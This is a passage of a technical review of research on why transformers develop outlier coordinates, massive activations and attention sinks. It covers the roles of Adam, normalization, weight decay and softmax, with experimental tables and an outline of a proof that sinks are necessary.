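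Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, ran this experiment on small transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 47. He started two copies of a network from equivalent weights that differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys, and trained them on the same data in the same order. To see how far rounding alone could separate the copies, he also trained a pair that differed by a perturbation of one part in ten million. With SGD, and with a version of Adam that divides all gradients by one shared number, the rotated copies stayed as close together as the perturbed pair. With ordinary Adam, the rotated copies' outputs differed after one step by about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed pair's. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the rotated copies' attention scores were 56 percent apart.

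This proves that Adam's path depends on the coordinates, but that dependence need not produce outliers. Two other researchers tested for outliers in 2024 by training a 12-million-weight model on simple children's stories. With Adam, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rose above 100. With SGD and momentum, which moves the weights along a running average of recent gradients, it stayed near zero, even though SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss and so gave outliers far more time to develop.

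*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared more optimizers on models with 130 million weights. These models used a single normalization scale and a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights add up to less than one. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of gradients in the numerator. Lower perplexity is better.

| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
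|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

Kaul and colleagues trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others. SGD without momentum still predicted much worse than Adam, so its low kurtosis might only mean that it had learned less. But that can't explain the low kurtosis of SGD with momentum, which was 5 even though it predicted slightly better than Adam. RMSProp's result suggests that dividing by each weight's typical gradient size is an important part of the cause.

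### Adam in rotated coordinates

Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam keeps that division but performs it in other coordinates. Each block of weights gets a random rotation, which is chosen before training and stays fixed. At every training step, OrthoAdam rotates the gradient, applies the usual Adam calculation, and rotates the resulting update back. It still gives different step sizes to different directions, but those directions no longer match the coordinates of the residual stream.

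In the largest model tested, with 1.4 billion weights, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the average kurtosis at tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0. Perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3, so the outliers had not measurably improved the model's predictions.

However, OrthoAdam was not enough by itself. When Kaul and colleagues restored LayerNorm in the 130-million-weight model, the kurtosis rose back to 188, and another normalization, with a separate scale for each coordinate, raised it to 381. Restoring the ordinary softmax raised it to 323. Much of that came from the first token, where the largest values seem to have a partly separate origin. In a model built like Llama 2, OrthoAdam without the modified softmax made no difference, and the kurtosis at later tokens was about 170 with either optimizer.

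Removing a possible cause and seeing no change does not rule it out. Elhage and colleagues removed the separate scales but kept Adam, and the outliers stayed. Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's coordinate-wise division but kept the separate scales, and the outliers also stayed. They disappeared only when both were gone. Similarly, when a biologist deletes one of two duplicate genes and sees no effect, the other copy may be compensating. The 2023 experiments showed that LayerNorm was not necessary for the outliers, but not that it plays no part.

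Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, instead replaced Adam with Muon, whose steps don't depend on how the coordinate axes are rotated. They kept Adam for the embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors, because using Muon there slowed training by a further 6 percent. They added a learned matrix after the table to spread out any outliers that arose in it, and switched to normalization with a single scale. Before the full run, they tried several combinations on 100 billion tokens.

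| Optimizer | Other changes | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | none | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | none | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | none | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | extra matrix | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | single scale | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | both | 0.04 |

Changing the optimizer for most of the weights barely helped, and using Muon for all of them still left a kurtosis of 361. Park and colleagues concluded that outliers that start anywhere in the network spread through the rest of it. They reported no run that combined Adam with both of the other changes, so we can't tell from their experiment how much Muon contributed to the final kurtosis of 0.04. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) also says that the optimizer's effect has to be separated from the architecture's.

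They then trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens using all three changes, which slowed training by about 2 percent, and the outliers never formed. With weights and activations stored in 4 bits, this model averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, while a comparison model trained with Adam averaged 26.5 and did about as well as guessing on several of the multiple-choice tests. In the shorter runs at ordinary precision, the two recipes had nearly identical scores, 41.4 and 41.5. The outliers make the model harder to compress and have no visible benefit.

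### How the alignment might arise

The experiments on optimizers leave open how dividing each weight's gradient separately leads to a few enormous coordinates. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, came closest to an explanation. They first measured each coordinate's typical size over many tokens and then took a kurtosis of those sizes, so their scale runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to d. With the values scaled so that their average square is 1, they showed that

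$$n^2 d\, K + C = S$$

where n is the number of tokens and K is their kurtosis. S adds up the squared similarities between the vectors of all pairs of tokens, and C does the same for all pairs of different coordinates. Rotating the stream leaves S unchanged, but it can move the total between K and C.

If every token had the same vector, the kurtosis K could range from 1, with the vector spread evenly across its d coordinates, to d, with the whole vector in one coordinate. Similar vectors therefore make large outliers possible, but whether they appear depends on the vectors' orientation. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, the layer with the most similar token vectors (average correlation peaked above 0.8) also had the highest kurtosis (above 1,000). He and colleagues acknowledged that the argument is not rigorous, since C could absorb the increase.

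They also found that outliers shrank with a lower learning rate and with a larger value of Adam's constant ε, which weakens the division for weights with small gradients. Outliers also shrank with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam's calculation in rotated coordinates that it learns during training. In one model with 125 million weights, kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 43.6 with the larger ε and to 5.1 with SOAP. When they expanded the one-step change in kurtosis in powers of the learning rate, the higher-order terms accounted for most of the growth. This fits the finding that large steps matter, but it doesn't predict which coordinates will grow or how far.

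He and colleagues attribute the extreme outliers in large models to an interaction between normalization and optimizers, such as Adam, that rescale the update to each weight. When they removed the normalization layers from a model with 7 billion weights and made other changes to keep training stable, Adam produced a peak kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 in the standard design, at a similar loss.

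The evidence that Adam is a cause of outlier coordinates is about as strong as the evidence for any claim about the origin of a structure inside a network, because when researchers changed the optimizer, the outliers disappeared at equal loss. How Adam produces them is understood only in outline. One clue is that Kaul and colleagues found the largest weights exactly where layers write to the outlier coordinates, and that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the text. Elhage and colleagues' independent-rotations model suggests that layers reinforce one another when they share coordinates, but nobody has a theory of how.

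### Useful coordinates for Adam

Adam's dependence on coordinates can also help training. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in randomly rotated coordinates that mixed all of a network's weights together. This slowed the training of a language model with 124 million weights by 16 percent and that of an image transformer by 96 percent. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same output neuron did no harm, which may help explain why OrthoAdam, which rotates each block of weights separately, did so little harm.

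The ordinary coordinates of the weights evidently contain structure that Adam can use to train faster. Developers choose Adam for that speed and get the outliers as a side effect, much as a useless gene variant spreads when it sits beside a beneficial one.

### Smaller signs of alignment

Outliers are the most obvious sign of a privileged basis, but ordinary coordinates may be slightly special too. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 12 language models, leaving out the first token of each sentence because its huge values would have inflated the results. The study matched each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, based on their responses to the same sentences, and then tested the match on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random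 rotation of one model's coordinates.

The gap is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, including a pair with the same design and different random seeds. The ordinary coordinates also did better than rotated ones at matching linguistic properties, such as grammatical correctness, and brain scans of people reading the same sentences. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did much better than the ordinary coordinates, so most of this information does not line up with single coordinates.

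In five sizes of Pythia model, the gap between ordinary and rotated coordinates grew from about 0.003 before training to about 0.014 after, so training produced most of it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that putting information in a few coordinates may stop different computations from interfering with one another, which would make the alignment adaptive, but they did not test this. They also suggest that Adam leads some residual coordinates to take most of their input from a few neurons, whose responses recur across models. Repeating the comparison on pairs of models trained with Adam and with OrthoAdam would help separate these explanations.

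## Where do massive activations come from?

An outlier coordinate is unusually large at most tokens. Massive activations are values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size that some coordinates reach at a few tokens, usually the first in the text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) quotes a 2024 definition that requires a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. Smaller models show the same pattern at lower values. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined four models, and the largest value was 280 in one with 135 million weights and 3,920 in one with 2.56 billion.

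Adam's dependence on coordinates helps explain why large values line up with single coordinates, but not why the values grow so large, why they appear at the first token, or why one coordinate carries them rather than another. Different causes determine whether massive activations exist, how large they are, how many there are, and which coordinates carry them.

### The path through a model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tracked the three largest coordinates through several open models. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, alternating between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. The first token looks ordinary until block 4, a feed-forward block, adds enormous values to a few of its coordinates. The middle blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same coordinates, so the large values stay almost unchanged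 in the residual stream. Block 62 then cancels the large values by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, block 14 of 72 adds the large values, and blocks 70 and 72 remove them.

A feed-forward block in these models takes two weighted sums of its input for each of its neurons, multiplies the two together, and adds up the products. For the tokens in question, its output at coordinate k is roughly

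$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input vector, s is a direction of length 1, and λ_k is a gain. A normalized vector with 4,096 coordinates has a length of about 64. If it points in a direction unrelated to s, its component along s is typically about 1, and so is the square. If it lines up closely with s, with a cosine of 0.9, the component is 58 and the square is about 3,300. The block therefore leaves most tokens alone and hugely amplifies the few that point the right way.

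The first token points in that direction because of its position. Attention can only draw on the current token and earlier ones, so the first token attends entirely to itself, and the attention block applies the same linear function to it in every text. In the models that Sun and colleagues studied, this function pushes the token toward s. When they tried each of the 32,000 items in Llama 2's vocabulary as the first token, 31,887 produced a massive activation, though the same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and newlines sometimes do, because they attend mostly to themselves in early attention heads.

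Other papers describe the trigger differently. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the values in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, where the normalization step's learned scales enlarge the first token before the feed-forward block multiplies it. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the values appear. These accounts are compatible, since a direction can depend heavily on one coordinate and the scales can enlarge it.

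The architecture allows a middle block to cancel the values early. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the matrices later layers use to read the residual stream respond unusually weakly to the massive coordinates, although those layers still write to them. A layer cannot correct a coordinate that it does not read. When they trained a 1.28-billion-weight model whose value matrix could not ignore any coordinate, the other reading matrices remained insensitive and the peak fell only from 2,270 to 2,120.

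Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also examined 21 checkpoints from the original model's training. By step 2,300, the feed-forward blocks' insensitivity distinguished the coordinates that would become massive, whereas the large gain λ distinguished them only by step 4,500. They acknowledge that this order does not prove the insensitivity caused the gain. They counted a coordinate as massive if it exceeded five times the median, a much looser cut-off than the one from 2024, so some of their results may concern milder outliers.

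### Changing the normalization

Normalization lets a network produce enormous values without passing them to the next layer at full size. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of them equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. The root mean square is about 22, so after normalization the two large coordinates are about 45 and the others about 0.045. The next layer receives almost the same vector whichever token produced it, and making the two coordinates ten times larger would hardly change what it receives. Sun and colleagues describe the result as constants built into the model, which attention heads can use to form attention sinks.

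To find out which parts of the design matter, the researchers trained 7-billion-weight models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part at a time. The sink ratio measures how many attention heads put heavy weight on a sink token.

| Change | Perplexity | Largest activation | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 520 | 44.7% |
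| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42.0% |
| Each coordinate squashed separately | 10.0 | 153 | 61.0% |
| Older, two-layer feed-forward block | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69.3% |
| Single linear layer as the feed-forward block | 12.5 | 688 | 58.9% |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 637 | 73.9% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 33.8% |

An extra normalization on the output limits how much any block can add to the residual stream. Squashing each coordinate separately removes the shared divisor, so a huge value in one coordinate no longer shrinks the rest. These changes cut the peak by at least 86 percent, and the models predicted text slightly better than the standard model. Predicting text well therefore does not require values in the thousands. The model with a peak of 520 still had large outliers, though, and would meet at least the first half of the 2024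 definition.

The feed-forward block matters less than its role in Llama 2 suggests. Models with a linear block, or with none, still built up values above 600, but gradually over many layers. Multiplicative and other nonlinear blocks reach such values in fewer layers and produce larger ones. Whether massive activations appear depends more on where a model normalizes than on which block amplifies them.

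### Gradients that collect on the first token

Normalization hides a vector's size from the next layer, so training may favor large sizes for a reason outside the forward computation. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, propose that the reason lies in the backward pass, which calculates each layer's gradient from the gradient of the layer after it.

An attention head's output at token t is a weighted sum of value vectors $v_s$ from the tokens it attends to, with weights $a_{ts}$. By the chain rule, the gradient for one value vector is a sum with the same weights,

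$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where L is the loss and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. If 1,000 tokens each put half their attention on the first token, any component that their gradients have in common adds up to 500 times its size at one token. The parts that differ at random partly cancel and add up to only about 16 times. Since each token gives out one unit of attention, the average token receives one unit in total, so the first token collects far more gradient than the others. Chen and colleagues call it a gradient sink.

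Normalization divides this gradient and the vector by roughly the same number. When the vector's root mean square is 22, a small change to it has 1/22 of its usual effect on the next layer, so the gradient passed back into the residual stream is also about 1/22 as large. A massive activation can therefore damp the gradient that collects at the attention sink. In models trained for the study and in four open ones, the first token's gradient at the attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. After normalization damped it, the gradient in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer.

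These measurements show only a correlation. To test for a cause, Chen and colleagues trained models with a small added function that shrank low-magnitude value vectors, such as those of sink tokens, along with their gradients. In a model with 300 million weights, the median ratio of the first token's gradient to the others' fell from 40.3 to 5.6. Massive activations shrank substantially, but attention sinks remained. Massive activations shrank similarly in a control that altered only the gradients of the value vectors. Because the control changed nothing in the forward calculation, it is good evidence that gradients during training help to create massive activations.

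McClendon and colleagues also found that the damping depends on the token's overall size, not on any one coordinate. In a model with 51 million weights, deleting the largest coordinate changed the token's root mean square by only about 5 percent. The gradient multiplied by the root mean square stayed nearly constant whichever large coordinate they deleted. They then inflated either the largest coordinate alone or the 16 largest together, raising the overall size by the same amount in both cases, and resumed training. Training removed 73 percent of the excess in one case and 71 percent in the other.

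However, this account explains how large a token must be to damp its gradient to a given level, but not why growth would stop above that level. One of Sun and colleagues' experiments also seems to conflict with it. When they calculated the loss only at positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio fell from 46 to 13 percent, but the largest activation rose tenfold to 38,470. Fewer sinks should mean less gradient to damp. Chen and colleagues could answer that the sink ratio counts heads and does not measure gradients, and that a few strong sinks might still collect a large gradient. Measuring the first token's gradient in such a run would test this.

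Attention sinks cannot be the only cause, because networks without attention also have massive activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found them in a small network that classified handwritten digits and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They propose that a large value moves a network's internal state away from the points where its neurons switch on or off, so that small changes to the input rarely alter the output. In both networks and in several transformers, massive activations grew at about the same time as resistance to adversarial changes, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors.

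They also deleted activations from a small image transformer. Deleting the four largest reduced the share of predictions that survived an attack from 40 to 22 percent, while deleting four random ones reduced it only to 39 percent. This shows that the finished network relies on the large values to resist attacks. It is weaker evidence about their origin, because ordinary training does not reward resistance to attacks that never occur in the training data. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations limit how much information sink tokens exchange with the rest. Both accounts may be right about what massive activations do without explaining how they began.

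### Weight decay and the size of the peak

When Sun and colleagues turned off weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, from 3,818 to 12,275. Perplexity got slightly worse, so the extra size didn't help the model. McClendon and colleagues varied the decay strength λ in their 51-million-weight model and found that the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling the decay roughly halves the peak.

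A balance between two forces would produce this relationship. Suppose training pushes a massive activation of size m upward with a strength that falls as 1/m, and weight decay pulls it down in proportion to m. Growth stops when

$$\frac{c}{m} = \lambda m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda}}$$

where c is a constant. With no decay there is no balance point, and in the run with λ = 0 the activation had not peaked by the time training ended. But McClendon and colleagues inferred the 1/m push from the measured peaks, so the formula describes the relationship without independently explaining it.

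The upward push depends on the optimizer. In Pythia with 410 million weights, McClendon and colleagues measured how strongly the loss gradient favoured growth in the weights that write to the large coordinates. Relative to the weights' size, the push was about 0.0001, while the decay coefficient was 0.01, so the raw gradient could not have kept the coordinates large. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by that weight's typical gradient size. After this division, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

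Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found something similar when they calculated the effect of one more AdamW step on a trained model. The step would have increased the massive activations at every layer. Most of the increase came from the running averages that AdamW had stored from earlier steps, and weight decay reduced it.

Other training settings also change the size of massive activations. With a quarter of the standard learning rate, the largest activation in Sun and colleagues' model was 1,447 instead of 3,818. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848 and perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) similarly reports that outliers in a 24-billion-weight model surged early in training and shrank as the learning rate fell. Measuring only the final model can therefore understate how large the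 activations were earlier in training.

Weight decay does not simply shrink the weights that produce a massive activation. As the activation declined in the 51-million-weight model, the size of those weights grew from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

### Which coordinates, and how many

The random seed determines which coordinates become massive. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of EleutherAI's 410-million-weight Pythia model that differed only in their seed. The three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one run, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third, with no overlap between runs.

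This is expected from the symmetry of the network. Adam applies the same rule to every weight, so renumbering the coordinates of the residual stream does not change how a network trains, although rotating the stream does. A network with coordinates 357 and 110 swapped throughout would train in the same way, with the two exchanged. Nothing in the architecture, the optimizer or the text favours either number, so which coordinate has the massive activations must depend on the random starting weights and the order of the data.

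The coordinates that carry massive activations are settled early in training. In the default run, the eventual top three held the first three ranks from about step 4,000 until training ended at step 143,000. In the 51-million-weight model, the lead passed from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The top three were the same for ten unrelated passages of text. Buri's fly populations also became fixed for one eye-colour allele by chance, but drift alone carried each allele to fixation, whereas in the network the optimizer sustains the coordinates after chance has picked them.

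The number of massive coordinates is harder to explain, and it shrinks as training continues. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in the 410-million-weight Pythia model, the top three coordinates' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent, mainly because the middle-ranked coordinates shrank. In the smaller models that McClendon and colleagues trained for less time, the coordinates' sizes still formed a continuous range, with no clear gap below the largest ones. The number of coordinates that carried the sink also varied from one to three across seeds.

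Why some large coordinates survive and others fade is unknown. AdamW pushed the coordinates that later collapsed about as strongly as those that lasted. The number of survivors also did not track the total attention to the sink. It would have if the network stopped adding carriers once the sink was strong enough.

### Why "optimizer artifact" is too simple

Adam alone probably does not explain massive activations, although the results on privileged bases suggest that it might. Kaul and colleagues had to change the softmax as well as the optimizer to remove the outliers, and the new softmax also reduced the attention that heads gave the first token. Sun and colleagues kept AdamW and cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 92 by changing the normalization. Chen and colleagues kept both the optimizer and the normalization, and shrank massive activations by altering only the gradients.

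The standard design gives a network a way to hide a vector's size, a token that collects too much gradient, and an optimizer that sustains growth in single coordinates. Removing any one of these can greatly reduce massive activations, so which one a researcher names as the cause depends on which they held fixed. The seed affects which coordinates carry the massive values, how many coordinates do, the layer where the values first appear, and the position of the sink token.

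*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues that networks need massive activations, and that training will recreate them wherever the architecture allows. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers could overwrite, and a protected stream, which they could only add to and from which the model produced its output. If massive activations arose because one stream had to serve as both scratch space and output, the protected stream should not have needed them. In models with 290 million weights, the largest coordinate in the protected stream averaged 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in an ordinary model. But it was 3.4 times as large at the first token as on average, a concentration the ordinary model did not show. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected stream raised the first-token ratio to 4.7.

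A simpler explanation is that the outlier was copied from the scratch stream. The protected stream receives its contents from the scratch stream through a learned function that initially copies its input unchanged, and both streams had an outlier at coordinate 22. Copying would produce this match even if the output had no use for the outlier. Deleting massive activations from a finished model can do severe damage, but these models performed about equally well whether their outliers were large or small. Their perplexities all fell between 55.4 and 57.7, including that of a model in which a different normalization had reduced the outlier to 6.8 times the median and removed its concentration on the first token.

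## Are attention sinks required by the task?

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives much of a head's attention regardless of its content. Massive activations usually appear at the same token. But when researchers changed the normalization, most of the massive activations disappeared and the sinks stayed, so sinks need a separate explanation. The most likely one starts with softmax, which makes each head's attention weights sum to one.

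### A head with nothing to fetch

Many heads respond to something specific that most text does not contain, so for most tokens their best output is close to zero. But if such a head scores 1,000 irrelevant tokens equally, it adds the average of their value vectors to the residual stream.

The head can avoid this if one token has a value vector close to zero. When that token's score is 11.5 above all the others, it receives 99 percent of the weight, and the output shrinks to about 1 percent of the irrelevant average.

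The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every token can attend to. Kaul and colleagues trained a model in which every token could attend to all of the first ten. A sink still formed at one of the ten, and each was equally likely to become it. Their modified softmax adds 1 to the denominator:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

With this change, the attention weights are all close to zero when all the scores are very negative. In a model with 130 million parameters, the change cut the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 percent, and the model predicted text as well as before.

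*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real head that works this way in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is the shortest of all, and the apostrophe's is the longest.

### A task that forces a sink

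The apostrophe head shows that a sink is convenient. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for a simplified version of its job a sink is unavoidable. In his task, one token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, including the trigger but leaving out the special first token. Everywhere else it must output zero. If the trigger is at position j, the target at position i is

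$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k & \text{if } i = j \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the tokens after the first carry the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the 7 is the trigger, the correct outputs for the four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 5. In the full task, each token is a vector. Three of its coordinates mark whether it is the first token, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the rest hold random content.

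Ran-Milo's main theorem applies to models with one softmax attention layer. As such a model's largest error across all sequences approaches zero, its attention on the first token must approach 100 percent at every position except the trigger, in all but a vanishing share of sequences.

The proof works by contradiction. Let V be the matrix that turns a token into what the head writes. The first token can attend only to itself and must produce zero, so V has to map it to almost nothing. Suppose the model solves the task but gives an ordinary token z at least 10 percent of the attention at some position where the output should be zero. Other tokens can't be cancelling z's contribution, because z could also appear in a sequence of two or three tokens, where there is almost nothing to cancel it. The shorter sequence gives z at least as much weight, since softmax divides by fewer terms. So z's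 contribution must be almost zero, and since z gets at least 10 percent of the attention, V must map it to almost nothing too.

The violation occurs with some fixed probability, so this has to hold for a whole set of tokens. Any such set contains two tokens that differ in only one content number. Ran-Milo places each of them just before a trigger at position 3. The correct averages differ, but V has erased both tokens, so in each case the model can output only some multiple of the trigger's vector. He picks the content number so that the difference between the correct averages doesn't lie along that vector. The model therefore gets at least one average wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it solves the task. A second argument extends the result to positions after the trigger.

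The theorem for several layers is weaker. It guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position other than the trigger, and it covers only stacks of single-head attention layers. Because it leaves out feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, it does not rule out a full transformer in which one layer writes something unwanted and a later one removes it. Ran-Milo's experiments did include residual connections. In a model with two layers and two heads per layer, every head formed a sink. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the first token, although the model solved the task and other heads had strong sinks.

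To find out whether softmax was responsible, Ran-Milo also constructed a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the number of tokens after the first, and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. The score is 1 if the current token is the trigger and the other token is not the first, and 0 otherwise. At ordinary positions all the weights are zero, so the output is zero. At the trigger, each token after the first gets a weight of 1/(j − 1), which gives exactly the right average. No position attends to the first token. Trained ReLU models also solved the task without sinks.

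Ran-Milo notes that the theorem would also hold for other attention rules, as long as the weights always add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises another token's weight. The theorem does not cover Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax, because its weights can add up to almost zero.

### How far the theorem reaches

The proof moves tokens to the start of a sequence, so it must assume that any pair of tokens that can occur together can also occur at positions two and three. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, note that this assumption is strong. They derive Ran-Milo's theorem from a more general result that does not need this assumption. Under conditions they checked in trained language models, a softmax head outputs zero for some of its tokens if and only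 if those tokens attend to a sink.

A head with nothing to fetch need not output exactly zero, however. Each token can attend to itself, a pattern Súkeník and colleagues call diagonal attention. The head then moves no information between tokens and acts like a small feed-forward layer. Diagonal attention is common in trained transformers, but less so than sinks. Súkeník and colleagues calculated the sum of squared weights that each pattern needs and found it smaller for sinks over a wide range of settings. Training with weight decay should therefore favour sinks, so the training procedure helps to determine which pattern a head learns.

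### Sinks and mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks serve the broader purpose of keeping tokens from mixing too much. Each attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average over other tokens. Over many layers, the vectors become more and more alike, until they no longer distinguish one token from another.

They support this with an upper limit on how much a change to one token can affect another several layers later. The limit is a sum over all the routes from the first token to the second, and each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. Suppose a sink takes 90 percent of the attention in every head, so that the weights between ordinary tokens are a tenth of what they would otherwise be. A route with three hops between ordinary tokens then contributes a thousandth as much.

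To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts the text, so the trained model uses that token to limit mixing. This is weaker evidence about why sinks arose, because removing a token that a model has learned to rely on disrupts the model in any case. When Barbero and colleagues trained small models with this token always in first place and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

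The account also predicts that larger models, and models trained on longer texts, should have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80 percent of their attention was 46 percent with 8 billion weights, 73 percent with 70 billion and 78 percent with 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues also trained models with about 120 million weights on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and became common at greater lengths, while the losses were similar. They took this as a sign that sinks may be a necessary side effect of training on long texts. A more direct test is whether a model without sinks can do well on long texts, and gated models, which have almost none, do.

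Súkeník and colleagues showed that, in principle, a head's value matrix and the residual connection can counteract mixing even when attention is spread evenly. But in most heads of the four trained models they measured, more even attention did make the tokens more alike, which supports Barbero and colleagues. Diagonal attention also prevents mixing, however, so the danger of over-mixing explains why heads concentrate their attention but not why they concentrate it on the first token.

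Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight model with the loss calculated only at positions from 2,048 to 6,144, so that it learned to predict only from long contexts. Its sink ratio was 5.8 percent, compared with 46 percent in the standard run, and its perplexity was slightly better (10.0 instead of 10.1). If sinks mainly protected long texts from over-mixing, this model should have had more of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks help heads to concentrate on nearby tokens when a model also has to predict from short contexts.

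*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also trained an eight-layer softmax model to recall information from a text, and found that sink strength depended heavily on which positions counted toward the loss. The first token received 31.6 percent of attention when the loss covered every position and 4.9 percent when it covered only the answer. Recall was about the same, at 32.0 and 33.3 percent, so the stronger sinks did not improve retrieval. They could still have helped with predictions at the other positions, where a retrieval head has nothing to retrieve. The 31.6 percent is the mean of three runs, at 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent, so chance also affects how strong a sink becomes.

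Sinks may not all serve the same function. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head write almost nothing from sinks that broadcast the same information to many tokens. The two kinds look identical in a plot of attention weights, and the sink ratio counts both.

### When sinks form in training

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small Llama-style models for 20,000 steps each, varying the setup. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30 percent of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. They were rarer with small learning rates and did not form at all when the model saw too little training data. Batch size made no difference.

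The content of the sink token hardly matters. Replacing the first token of every training text with a random one still left a clear sink at the first position in 27 percent of heads. Randomizing the first two tokens moved most of the sinks to the second token, and putting one fixed token at the second or third position moved the sink to that token.

Gu and colleagues then gave each head a built-in sink, an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. This slot became a sink in 73 percent of heads, the first token was no longer a sink in any head, and the loss barely changed (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they replaced the zero value with a large fixed vector, the sink returned to the first token. The sink's location therefore depended on how little attention there added to the output. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention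 Sink Mechanism* similarly reports that removing the sink token's value vector restored sinks in models whose massive activations had been completely suppressed.

Gu and colleagues removed the sinks by replacing softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each token separately and doesn't make the attention weights sum to one. The loss fell slightly in a small model (from 3.73 to 3.70) and rose slightly in one with a billion parameters (from 3.07 to 3.10). When they kept the sigmoid but divided the attention weights by their sum, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads. The two experiments differ mainly in whether the weights must sum to one, so they isolate the effect of that rule fairly well.

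### Head size and quality of training

In their 7-billion-weight runs, Sun and colleagues also found that raising the head dimension (the length of a head's query and key vectors) from 8 to 128 increased the sink ratio from 4.1 to 46 percent. They explain that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink token's key well apart from all the other keys.

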